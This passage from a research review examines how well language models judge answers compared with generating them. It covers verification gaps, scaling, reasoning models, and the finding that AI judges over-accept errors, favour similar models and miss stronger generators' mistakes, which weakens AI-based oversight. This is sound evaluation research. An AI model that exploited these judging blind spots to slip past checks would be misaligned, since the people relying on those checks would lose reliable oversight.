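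Lin and colleagues then divided the questions further by whether the candidate was correct. F1 cannot be calculated for a group with no correct candidates, because calculating recall would require dividing by zero. They still report scores for these groups, sometimes calling them accuracy, and it is unclear what those scores measure.

Their partial correlation avoids the problem by holding the candidate's correctness fixed. An invented example shows why this matters. A judge can answer 100 of 200 questions, and it accepts 90% of correct candidates and rejects 40% of wrong ones regardless of whether it knows the answer:

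| | Questions the judge can answer | Questions it cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 80 | 30 |
| Correct candidates accepted | 72 | 27 |
| Wrong candidates | 20 | 70 |
| Wrong candidates rejected | 8 | 28 |
| Right verdicts | 80 of 100 | 55 of 100 |

This judge doesn't use its knowledge, yet it is right 80% of the time on questions it can answer and 55% of the time on the others. The correlation between answering correctly and judging correctly is 0.27. The candidate's correctness has a correlation of 0.50 with answering correctly and 0.53 with judging correctly. Multiplying these two gives 0.27, so the candidate's correctness accounts for the whole link between answering and judging, and the partial correlation controlling for it is zero.

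On real data, Lin and colleagues found partial correlations that were mostly positive but low. Their main results cover 33 combinations of judge and dataset, using MMLU-Pro, the word problems in GSM8K and the writing tasks in MT-Bench. The partial correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of these combinations and never exceeded 0.5. On the other five datasets, it was below 0.3 in 46 of 55 combinations and again never exceeded 0.5.

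They conclude that the ability to judge is "largely independent" of the ability to generate, which seems too strong. If a judge can answer half of the questions and gives the right verdict on half of the candidates, a correlation of 0.28 means that it judges correctly 64% of the time when it can answer and 36% when it can't. Easy questions also limit how high the correlation can be. A judge that answers 85% of questions correctly and gets 97% of verdicts right can't have a plain correlation above 0.42, even if it misjudges only on questions it couldn't answer.

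### The habit of accepting answers

Much of the weak correlation seems to come from judges accepting too many answers. On MMLU-Pro, every judge accepted more candidate answers than were correct, by 11 to 22 per 100. On the MT-Bench writing tasks, the excess was 23 to 36 per 100. The excess equals the number of wrong candidates accepted minus the number of correct ones rejected, so a judge with an excess of 22 accepted at least 22 wrong candidates per 100.

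When a judge accepts nearly every answer, whether its verdict is right depends almost entirely on whether the answer is right, so its own knowledge makes little difference. Lin and colleagues had already told the judges to solve each question independently before giving a verdict, but the correlations rose by about 0.35 on average when they gave each judge its own earlier answer as a reference. This suggests that the judges often knew the answer but had not used it.

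The size of the effect is uncertain. With 100 questions, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, and three candidates for the same question are not independent tests. On the easier word problems, the judges failed too rarely for a useful comparison. Mistral Medium 3 answered every question in one set correctly, so its partial correlation there is undefined, although the paper lists it as zero. MMLU-Pro, with 1,400 questions, gives the most reliable figures, which range from 0.13 to 0.29.

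In the four conversation subtasks, "generating" meant choosing the better of two chatbot replies, and "judging" meant deciding whether another model had chosen correctly, so these subtasks compare one kind of judging with another. None of the 11 judges had reasoning training, and all the candidate answers came from weaker models, so the study can't show how well a current model would judge answers from an equally capable one.

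### Who wrote the answers?

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on whose answers it judges. Stephan, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Calculation to Adjudication*, gave judges two solutions to a mathematics problem and asked whether both, one or neither was correct. The best judges were right more than 95% of the time when both solutions were correct, and did worst when both were wrong. When only one was correct, the judges tended to choose the solution from the model that was better at mathematics overall. If the weaker model was right, the judges' accuracy was often below 20%.

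Stephan and colleagues suspect that better models write more convincingly, and they could predict 70% to 75% of verdicts from simple features of style. They also report that the solving accuracy of the judge and of the candidate models explains at least 85% of the variation in judging accuracy. This gives little support to Tan and colleagues, because Stephan and colleagues analyzed each judge separately. A single judge's solving accuracy varies only between datasets, so most of the explained variation must come from the candidates and the difficulty of the problems.

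An older study of trivia questions shows how the choices of candidates and measure can together mislead. In *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation* (2024), Oh, Kim and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 answer 905 questions and judge one another's answers, along with those of a weaker model, Vicuna 13B. In the table below, the columns for accepting everything and for wrong answers accepted are calculated from their figures. The last two columns cover only questions that the judge itself had answered correctly.

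| Judge | Own answers correct | Verdicts correct | Verdicts correct if it accepted everything | Wrong answers accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79% | 62% | 67% | 68% | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 80% | 64% | 20% | 0.85 |
| PaLM-2 | 66% | 70% | 71% | 84% | 0.88 |

Oh and colleagues stress that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged less accurately than they answered, while PaLM-2 judged more accurately than it answered. GPT-4's shortfall came entirely from judging Vicuna's answers, which often continued into new questions. GPT-4 judged 64% of Vicuna's answers correctly, but 87% to 88% of the other models' answers, almost exactly its own accuracy at answering. PaLM-2 would have scored slightly higher as a judge by accepting every answer, so its result is not evidence that it judges well.

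Ranking the judges by F1 nearly reverses the correct order. PaLM-2 comes first, although it accepted 84% of wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly, and GPT-4 comes last, although it accepted only 20%. GPT-4 was the only judge with much ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it was also the best generator. With only three models this is weak evidence, but it supports a link between generating and judging more than it supports a paradox.

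Models have particular trouble judging their own answers. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt JudgeBench with answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64% to 45%. GPT-4o's score also fell, but only from 57% to 54%, so harder answer pairs explain only part of Claude's drop.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested 14 models that are now several generations old on mathematics, trivia, truthfulness and chat. Each model answered a question several times and then picked the best of its own answers. The chosen answers were significantly better than answers picked at random in only two of the tests, and then by only two to three percentage points. The strongest models' choices were usually slightly better than random picks.

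This experiment measures the generation-verification gap, so a result near zero means that judging added almost nothing, not that the model judged less accurately than it answered. Choosing can't help when a model's answers to a question are all right or all wrong. The result also depends heavily on the wrong answers. When Jiang and colleagues replaced wrong trivia answers with correct answers to different questions, the models chose much better than random.

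### What the judge has to do

A model may misjudge an answer because it doesn't know the relevant fact. To rule this out, *Can LLMs Judge Better Than They Generate?* (Bandyopadhyay, 2026) gave two models a passage that contained the information they needed. Each model answered questions about the passage and then judged its own answers. The models were more accurate at answering than at judging on three of four reading benchmarks. The exception was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts.

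The models seem not to have checked the answers carefully against the passage, though being able to do so should give the judge an advantage on these tasks. Bandyopadhyay measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the text influences the next token, and found that the models attended to the passage three to five times more when answering than when judging. When judging, they hardly attended to the candidate answer. Attention is an imperfect guide to what a model uses, but this fits the overacceptance that Lin and colleagues found. Further training on answering made the models accept even more answers, while training on judging made their own answers worse.

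*How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) tested 14 models on pragmatics, the part of language use that depends on context. For example, a good reply to "How old is the current king of France?" points out that France has no king. Many of the models were better at judging whether language was suitable than at producing suitable language themselves, sometimes by a wide margin.

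Some of that margin comes from guessing. In one set of questions with false assumptions, Mistral 7B corrected the assumption 2% of the time but judged 33% of replies correctly, the same rate as choosing at random among the three available labels. In a logic task, Llama 3.1 8B supplied a valid missing word 3% of the time and judged 51% of conclusions correctly, about as well as a coin flip. Other differences come from formatting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 5% as a judge in the logic task largely because it did not answer in the required form.

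A third task gives a fairer comparison because both roles involve choosing between two options. The models either chose the word that suited the context, such as "a" or "the", or judged whether a completed sentence was appropriate. GPT-4o chose correctly 67% of the time and judged correctly 92% of the time. Judging had a real advantage here because the models tended to write "a" where the context required "the", but recognized the error when they saw it.

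The newest models showed no such advantage. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the right word but judged only 86% and 82% of the sentences correctly. In the logic task, GPT-5 was perfect in both roles; GPT-4.1 completed 69% of the conclusions correctly but judged only 41% correctly.

The link between generating and judging also varied between tasks, even within a single model. GPT-4o correctly completed 92% of the logical conclusions on items it had judged correctly and 14% on items it had misjudged. In the word-choice task, it did worse on items it had judged correctly (64%) than on items it had misjudged (100%). Sieker and Zarrieß did not control for whether the judged answer was correct, so some of the link in the logic task may have the same source as the 0.27 in the invented example.

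### Mismatches that remain

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from differences in task, measure and candidate answers. JudgeBench averages over subjects, and models are better at judging in some and better at answering in others. MR-GSM8K also tests whether models can find and explain errors, and the paradox in the trivia study depends largely on one weak model's messy answers. But a better generator can be the worse judge even within a single study. Stephan and colleagues tested two versions of Qwen 2.5 on the same problems and candidate solutions. The 72-billion-parameter version was the best of their models at solving the problems. When exactly one of two solutions was correct, though, the 14-billion version judged the pair correctly more often on all three datasets, for example 77% against 64% on GSM8K.

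Special training can also separate a model's ability to judge from its ability to generate. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41% when Tan and colleagues prompted it to judge, while a version that the company Skywork had trained to score answers reached 62%. Part of that difference comes from the scoring rule, because a model that scores each answer separately can't change its verdict when the answers are reordered. *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a separately trained program can read strong signals about the quality of answers from the internal activity of small models that generate poorly. If so, a model's written verdicts may understate what it could contribute to judging.

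## Does the gap grow as models get larger and learn to reason?

To find out whether evaluation lag is getting better or worse, researchers have to measure how well models produce and judge answers as models get larger, or in the same model before and after further training, because comparing models released at about the same time cannot show a trend. Two large studies that measure such changes seem to disagree. Song and colleagues found that larger models benefit more from judging their own answers, while Lu and colleagues found that the strongest reasoning models hardly benefit.

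### Early measurements at OpenAI

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) raised this question in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. They trained five OpenAI models of increasing capability to summarize one aspect of a passage, judge whether a summary had flaws, and describe a flaw. Each model learned all three tasks together by imitating human examples, so it had the same knowledge available for each.

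They measured all three abilities in the same unit, the quality of the resulting summary. The generation score is the average quality of a single summary. The discrimination score is the average quality of the summary the model picks from two, based on its own estimate of whether each has flaws. The critique score is calculated the same way, except that the choice depends on how severe a flaw the model's written critique identifies, as judged by a human. The generator-discriminator gap is the discrimination score minus the generation score, which makes it the generation-verification gap for two answers per question. The generator-critique gap is the critique score minus the generation score. The critique-discriminator gap is the discrimination score minus the critique score, and a positive gap suggests that a model can detect flaws it doesn't explain.

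Choosing between two answers to the same question is a fair test, because the judge gets no credit for recognizing which questions are easy. But the result still depends on the generator. If the generator is right with probability *p*, and the judge picks the right answer from a mixed pair with probability *q*, then

gap = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (2*q* − 1)

A judge with a *q* of 75% adds 12.5 percentage points when the generator is right half the time, but only 4.5 points when it is right 90% of the time.

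Saunders and colleagues found positive generator-discriminator and generator-critique gaps on every task the models could do at all. For summaries, both gaps may have grown slightly with model size. The critique-discriminator gap for summaries stayed positive and roughly constant, so larger models were no closer to explaining all the flaws they could detect. On artificial tasks with known answers, this gap was positive for logic puzzles but negative for addition and reading comprehension.

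Larger models also wrote summaries that were harder to fault. Labelers found no flaw in more than 30% of the best model's summaries, compared with less than 15% of the worst model's. But larger models were still better at finding real flaws in their own work, so their judging kept pace with their writing. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think this trend was fundamental. They also did not know whether it would hold if both abilities were trained with reinforcement learning, the method that later produced reasoning models.

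The human labels were also unreliable. Labelers working alone found flaws in 54% of one set of model-written summaries, and those who could see the model's critiques found flaws in 78%. The larger models' summaries may therefore have seemed better partly because people missed their flaws.

### A scaling law for base models

Song and colleagues avoided this problem by using mathematics questions with known answers. They tested only base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions or reason at length, because that later training might affect generation and judging differently. The models were from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to each question and judged each answer once.

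For a question *x*, let *p*(*x*) be the share of the 128 answers that are correct, and *q*(*x*) the share that are correct among those the judge keeps. For answers that are simply right or wrong, the two versions of the generation-verification gap are

gap = average over questions of [*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)]

relative gap = average over questions of [*q*(*x*) − *p*(*x*)] / [1 − *p*(*x*)]

Improving from 50% to 52% on a question adds two points to the gap for that question, and so does improving from 90% to 92%. The relative gap is the share of the remaining errors that the improvement removes, so it is 4% in the first case and 20% in the second.

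Song and colleagues tried several judging prompts. One used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" as against "Incorrect". Others asked for a short justification followed by a verdict or a score from 1 to 10, or ran a knockout tournament between answers. These are the results for Qwen 1.5 on the school mathematics test GSM8K, keeping answers that scored at least 8:

| Parameters | Accuracy before filtering | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
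|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The relative gap rises with size, apart from a dip at 7 billion parameters. Song and colleagues conjecture that each tenfold increase in pre-training compute (the number of calculations used) adds about the same amount to the relative gap. This amount differs between model families. They found no such trend in the absolute gap, which stays near two points here from 4 billion parameters upwards.

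The scaling law also depends on the prompt. With one version of the "Correct" or "Incorrect" prompt, filtering lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 5.6 points. Prompts that asked for a justification gave more stable results.

Very small models gained little or nothing. Song and colleagues report that almost no prompt gave a positive gap for three of them, although their tables clearly support this only for the smallest Qwen 1.5 model. The smallest Qwen 2 and Llama 2 models gained less than one point with the justification prompts, but up to 4.6 points with some versions of the "Correct" or "Incorrect" prompt.

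A rising relative gap is weaker evidence of better judging than it seems. If all questions are equally hard, dividing the formula for verifier gain by 1 − *p* gives

relative gap = *p* × (TPR − FPR) / *a*

where *a* is again the share of answers accepted. This increases with *p* even if the judge's two rates stay the same. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones. With a generator that is right 33% of the time, the relative gap is 5.8%. With one that is right 75% of the time, it is 12.3%. The relative gap has doubled although the judge has not changed. In the Qwen 1.5 results, the absolute gap hardly changed between the models with 4 and 72 billion parameters, while the share of wrong answers fell by half. Much of the rise in the relative gap comes from that fall.

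Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that varied the judge and the generator separately. The gap grew when only the judge got larger, so larger models were better judges. It shrank when only the generator got larger, which Song and colleagues attribute to errors that are harder to detect. When a model judges its own answers, both roles change together and the two effects largely cancel. Using a small model to judge a larger one did not always help.

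The Sudoku results show that a judge also needs a minimum level of ability. The puzzles were four squares by four, small enough to check easily, yet filtering barely helped the smaller Qwen 2 models. It raised the largest one's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%. Large size did not guarantee a gain, since filtering made the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 slightly worse.

### What happens when the rounds are repeated

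When the gap is positive, a developer can improve the generator by training it on the answers the judge accepted, and then repeat the process. Song and colleagues did this with four Qwen 1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on GSM8K. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. On MATH, a harder test, this took about four rounds.

Accuracy rose during these rounds, but the answers became less varied. Given many attempts at a question, the trained models were less likely than before to get at least one right. This happened when the 72-billion-parameter model judged the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, but not when the answers were filtered using the answer key. Any imperfect judge accepts some wrong answers, and training on those makes the generator repeat them.

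A gap near zero can therefore mean that training has already used up what the judge could contribute, not necessarily that the model has become a worse judge.

### Reasoning models and their own answers

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models, including base models and models trained to reason, with between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. They used nine benchmarks covering mathematics, logic puzzles, science, common sense and general knowledge. The models they call DeepSeek are smaller Qwen models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each judge assessed answers from itself, from other models in its family, and from models in other families. They measured verifier gain, which is the judge's precision minus the generator's accuracy.

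Models that solved more problems judged answers more accurately, whether the answers were their own, from other models in their family, or from other families. But they also accepted more of the wrong answers written by themselves or their family, and slightly fewer of those from other families. The gain from judging their own answers was small and did not increase with their accuracy. For Qwen 3 and DeepSeek, the strongest families, this gain was almost zero, and their largest gains came from judging other families' answers.

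Comparing models before and after post-training shows the same pattern. Post-training raised problem-solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen 2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen 3. As judges, the post-trained models rejected fewer correct answers, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers, so their gain from judging their own answers was smaller than the base models' gain. The gain from judging other model families' answers rose substantially after post-training, especially for Qwen 3.

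Part of this last improvement may come from Lu and colleagues counting the base and trained versions of a model as separate families. The "other-family" answers that the trained Qwen 3 judges assessed therefore included weaker ones from the base Qwen 3 models, while those that the base judges assessed included stronger ones from the trained models. Weaker answers usually leave more room for improvement, so gains were slightly easier for the trained judges to achieve.

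The experiment may also have understated how much reasoning models could gain from judging themselves. Lu and colleagues limited each output to 8,192 tokens and discarded any that lacked a final answer in the required format. Reasoning models write the most on hard problems, so these rules probably removed many of their failures.

### Similar models and checkable tasks

Lu and colleagues suspected that judges favor answers resembling their own. To test this, they converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared two models' embeddings on the same problems. The more similar the judge's solutions were to the generator's, the more wrong answers the judge accepted. Across 108 pairings of models from different families, greater similarity also went with a smaller gain. For pairings within a family, the gains were too small to show a clear pattern.

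This doesn't prove that the resemblance itself misleads the judge. Two strong models will often write similar solutions because both are right. A strong generator also leaves a judge less room to improve the results, and its errors are harder to spot. A cleaner test would compare judges of equal ability, some similar to the generator and some not, on the same wrong answers. The advice to choose a judge that reasons differently from the generator is sensible either way.

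The gains also depended on the type of task, and were larger for school and competition mathematics, Sudoku and a logic task called 3SAT than for the tests of knowledge. In 3SAT, the generator has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions, while the judge only has to check each condition. Multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers) has no comparably easy check, and its gains were lower even though it is also mathematics. Models gained more on tasks that were easier to solve, but only when they judged another model's answers. They gained little from judging their own answers on any task.

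### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest. Song and colleagues found that only the relative gap grew with model size. Their absolute gap did not grow, and neither did the other study's verifier gain, which is also an absolute measure. Both studies found that stronger models are more useful than weaker ones for judging answers they didn't produce.

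The studies differ mainly in the models they tested. When Song and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with models trained to follow instructions, the scaling law disappeared in two of the three families. It remained in the third, Llama 2 chat, which had only three models. The scaling law therefore describes base models, and it was already unreliable before reasoning training became common. Lu and colleagues likewise found larger gains from self-judging in the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

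The choice of measure can't explain everything, though. An absolute gain close to zero is also close to zero in relative terms, unless the generator is almost perfect. Reasoning training seems to remove the benefit of self-judging.

### Has judging stalled, or has generation absorbed it?

Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models already check their work while they write, so a separate round of judging adds little. They searched the models' outputs for phrases such as "let me check", "wait" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen 3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

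For example, suppose a model drafts 1,000 answers, of which 600 are right. It then checks them, accepting 570 of the right answers and 200 of the wrong ones, so 74% of the accepted answers are right, 14 points more than before checking. Reasoning training then teaches the model to run the same check while writing and to start again whenever a draft fails. If new drafts are as good as old ones, 74% of its finished answers will be right. When an experimenter asks the model to judge these answers, it applies the same check and accepts them all, so accuracy stays at 74%.

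| | Judging first drafts | Judging finished answers |
|---|---|---|
| Generator accuracy | 60% | 74% |
| True positive rate | 95% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 100% |
| Verifier gain | +14 points | 0 points |

This judge now looks useless by the usual measures because it accepts every error and adds nothing. Its check is exactly as good as before, but the model's answers already include the benefit of judging. The gain from judging could also be small if the model's judging had stalled while its answers improved for other reasons, so measuring the gain alone isn't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

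Counting phrases such as "wait" can't settle this either, because a model can write them without changing anything. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined whether the checks improved the answers. They collected 3,427 solutions to mathematics problems from each of eight reasoning models and marked every point where a model reached a possible answer. More than 90% of the later reasoning confirmed the answer already reached, and usually less than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

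*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) similarly found that reasoning models recheck their work often but with diminishing benefit. Absorption could still explain the missing gain, although this finding seems to count against it, because the gain was small to begin with. A separate round of judging added only about two points for most of the Qwen 1.5 base models on GSM8K. Checks that add 1.4 to 3.5 points are similar in size, although the comparison is rough because the models and problems differ. Kang and colleagues also counted only what came after a complete answer, and a model may correct many mistakes before then.

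Their second experiment suggests a different explanation. They trained two smaller models on worked solutions that stopped at either the first or the sixth appearance of an answer, keeping the total amount of text equal. The longer solutions raised final accuracy by about four points more than the shorter ones. Almost all of that gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points from later corrections. Kang and colleagues suspect that the longer solutions help by showing several routes to the same answer. If so, text that looks like checking can improve generation without teaching a model to check.

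### Testing the judge on the same answers

A more direct test is to give a model the same candidates to judge before and after training. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, did this with three small Qwen 2.5 models. They trained one copy of each to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge its own solutions, using reinforcement learning and an answer key in both cases. All the copies then judged solutions written by a separate reasoning model:

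| Parameters | Judging accuracy before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

The two smaller models got no better at judging, or got worse, as they learned to solve problems. Chen and colleagues conclude that better generation does not bring better judging, but their largest model fits that conclusion less well. Learning to solve problems improved its judging by 4.4 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points it gained from learning to judge. They report only overall accuracy, so some of these changes may come from the models accepting more or fewer answers.

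They also tested whether training helps a model notice mistakes while it is writing, as the absorption explanation requires. GPT-4.1 inserted errors into partly finished solutions, and the 7-billion-parameter models had to continue from there. The copy trained to solve problems recovered from the errors only slightly more often than the original model, while the copy trained to judge did so much more often. So there is little sign that small models learn to check their work just from this kind of training in solving problems.

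Training in the other direction worked better. Copies trained only to judge solved about as many problems as copies trained to solve them. At 7 billion parameters, the copies trained to judge averaged 38.4%, compared with 38.9% for those trained to solve, and used about a quarter of the tokens. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar approach in a much larger model. Its developers observed that even advanced reasoning models often cannot reliably tell whether their own plausible-looking solutions are correct. They therefore added a round of training in judging whenever progress in generation slowed, and report that generation then improved faster.

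### Frontier models in 2026

Recent results for stronger models suggest that judging is still improving. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compared how well open and commercial models judge proofs. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen 3.5 35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The paper calls this difference small given how much larger the frontier models are, but Gemini's average error rate was about half of Qwen's (12.3% against 23.4%). The smaller models were more likely to accept flawed proofs. Prompt wording could matter even more than the choice of model, since one prompt lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3%.

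Self-judging remains the weak point. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared a single model judging candidate answers with the consensus of several different models, and the consensus did better on all seven benchmarks. Agreement was also a useful signal in a stronger panel of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, so the result was not only due to using a weak judge, or just one judge on easy tests. Replacing the usual panel with the stronger one changed the results by about one point or less on six of the benchmarks, but raised accuracy from 33.3% to 43.3% on the other. Some of a panel's advantage may come from having more votes than a single judge, rather than from differences between the models.

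The clearest contrast comes from research-level proofs. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, each asking a model to prove a result from a recent paper in theoretical computer science. Working alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 30%, Claude Opus 5 solved 33% and GPT-5.6 Pro solved 68%. Models judged one another's proofs competently but their own poorly. When Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted its own proof, its repeated verdicts were unanimous in 93.4% of cases, so asking it again would seldom have revealed a mistake.

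Critiques from a different model separated right proofs from wrong ones much better. They would rank a right proof above a wrong one 85% to 90% of the time. When a system that combines many model calls used these critiques to select proofs, its success rate rose from 54–55% to 71%. The system's two models were Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, which Lu and colleagues would count as one family, so a useful second judge doesn't have to come from another developer.

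These success rates depend on an automated grader, also a Gemini model, which compared each proof with the published one. The grader agreed with human experts on just over 90% of a set of 100 proofs. Errors at that rate could shift the scores by several points, but they probably don't explain a 16-point rise.

Reasoning models most likely judge better than their predecessors and have already removed some of the errors they can recognize, but miss the rest both when they answer and when they check their own answers. Neither of the two explanations fits the frontier results on its own. If judging had stalled completely, judges would not have become more useful on other models' answers. Absorption alone doesn't explain why a second model finds so many errors that the first one missed.

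Telling these effects apart would take two measurements on the same model. The first is its true and false positive rates on a fixed set of answers from several generators, before and after reasoning training. If those rates improve, the model has become a better judge, regardless of how much it gains from judging its own answers. For the second, an experimenter would interrupt the trained model at its first complete answer, then have a fresh copy judge both that draft and the finished answer. If judging helps with the drafts but not with the finished answers, the model already gets the benefit of judging while it generates. If judging helps with neither, but another model of similar strength still finds the errors, the model is missing errors that more checking of the same kind won't catch.

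## Are the mistakes of stronger models harder to detect?

A judge can improve and still fall behind, because the models it judges are improving too. A stronger generator makes fewer mistakes, but if those mistakes are harder to spot, the judge will catch a smaller share of them. Song and colleagues saw signs of this when they made only the generator larger. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested it more thoroughly in *Variation in Verification* by giving the same judges wrong answers from weaker and stronger generators.

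### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters both answer problems and judge answers. They took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 general knowledge problems, and 901 problems on logic and graduate-level science from 12 benchmarks. Every model answered every problem 64 times, and the researchers used the average share of right answers across the models to measure how easy each problem was. The models then judged eight of each model's answers, four right and four wrong where possible, without an answer key.

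As problems became easier, the judges accepted more of the correct answers, but there was no clear trend in how many wrong answers they accepted. The judges tended to work out their own answer and compare it with the one they were judging. On harder problems their own answer was more often wrong, which led them to reject correct answers. In the hard group of problems, the judge's own solution contained an error in 39.1% of these mistaken rejections.

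A stronger generator mainly made wrong answers harder to catch. In mathematics, Qwen 2.5 72B, acting as a judge, rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those from Qwen 3 32B. This comparison used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once, so the errors came from the same set of problems. The pattern was similar for nearly all the judges and in all three subject areas. Wrong answers from weak generators often contained contradictions or obvious mistakes, while a strong generator might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there.

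The drop from 68% to 17% may overstate the effect. The judge and the stronger generator are both Qwen models, and Lu and colleagues found that judges accept more wrong answers from models similar to themselves. Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute. If a key marks a right answer as wrong, a judge that accepts the answer seems to have missed an error. A strong generator has fewer answers marked wrong, so such cases would make up a larger share of them.

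A better judge can still miss a larger share of errors if the generator improves too. Suppose a developer replaces Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen 3 32B and also gets a new judge, which accepts a quarter fewer wrong answers from any generator. On these numbers, the old judge accepts 32% of Llama's wrong answers and 83% of Qwen's. The new judge would accept 62% of Qwen's, so the share of errors that get through would nearly double after the developer replaced both models. The total number of errors that get through can still fall, because the stronger generator makes fewer of them.

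### When a better judge helps

On average across all problems, models that solved more problems were also better judges. The link was most consistent on problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time. On these problems, the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9.

On hard problems, solved 10% to 30% of the time, greater ability helped much less. Balanced accuracy in mathematics leveled off at about 65%, and in the other subjects it hardly rose at all. On the hard logic and science questions it was below 50%, which means that the judges accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. On easy problems, judging improved steadily with ability, then rose sharply among judges that could solve about 90% of them. (The paper's introduction describes the easy and hard cases the other way round, but its detailed results support this version.)

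Weaker generators make errors that are easier to detect, so filtering answers with the same judge can narrow the accuracy gap between weak and strong generators. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o filter answers from Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B to 181 fairly easy mathematics problems. This reduced the gap from 10.3 to 2.5 percentage points, or by 75.7%. It was a favorable case. Across whole subject areas, filtering mostly closed 30% to 50% of the gap. Part of the effect would occur even if all errors were equally easy to detect, because a weaker generator makes more errors for the judge to remove.

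When the generator was strong, using a better judge helped little. GPT-4o was hardly more useful than the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B, because both caught fewer errors. Most of the 15 models are now well behind the best available, but Zhou and colleagues report that stronger generators' errors were also harder to detect when the judges were reasoning models or the much larger Qwen 3 235B.

### When two models make the same mistake

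A judge may also miss an error because it would have made the same one. If the generator and the judge always fail on the same questions in the same way, their agreement is no evidence that an answer is right.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out the simplest case, in which two models judge the same true-or-false claims. If they accept false claims at rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, and their errors on those claims have a correlation of *r*, then

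share of false claims both accept = *f*₁ × *f*₂ + *r* × √[*f*₁ × (1 − *f*₁) × *f*₂ × (1 − *f*₂)]

For example, suppose that half of the claims are true and that each model accepts 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. If their errors on true claims are correlated to the same degree, the formula gives:

| Correlation between errors | True claims both accept | False claims both accept | Share of jointly accepted claims that are false |
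|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 4% | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 12% | 12.3% |
| 1 | 90% | 20% | 18.2% |

One model alone would also be wrong about 18.2% of the claims it accepts, so a second model adds nothing if its errors are perfectly correlated with the first's. In practice the errors are usually only partly correlated, so agreement between the models is still some evidence that a claim is right, but weaker evidence than it seems.

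Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so a measure of how alike their mistakes are has to correct for accuracy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) does this with CAPA, which has the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates both the observed agreement and the agreement expected by chance differently.

Observed agreement is the average chance that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, based on the probabilities they assign to the options. Chance agreement is the figure for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. With *m* options per question, and models that give the right option average probabilities of *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is

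*p*₁ × *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) / (*m* − 1)

Two unrelated models that are right half the time on ten-option questions would agree about 28% of the time. If they actually agree 60% of the time, their CAPA is 0.45.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-form answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that were more like themselves. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the judge. The control is imperfect because accuracy was measured on the multiple-choice version, while the judges marked free-form answers.

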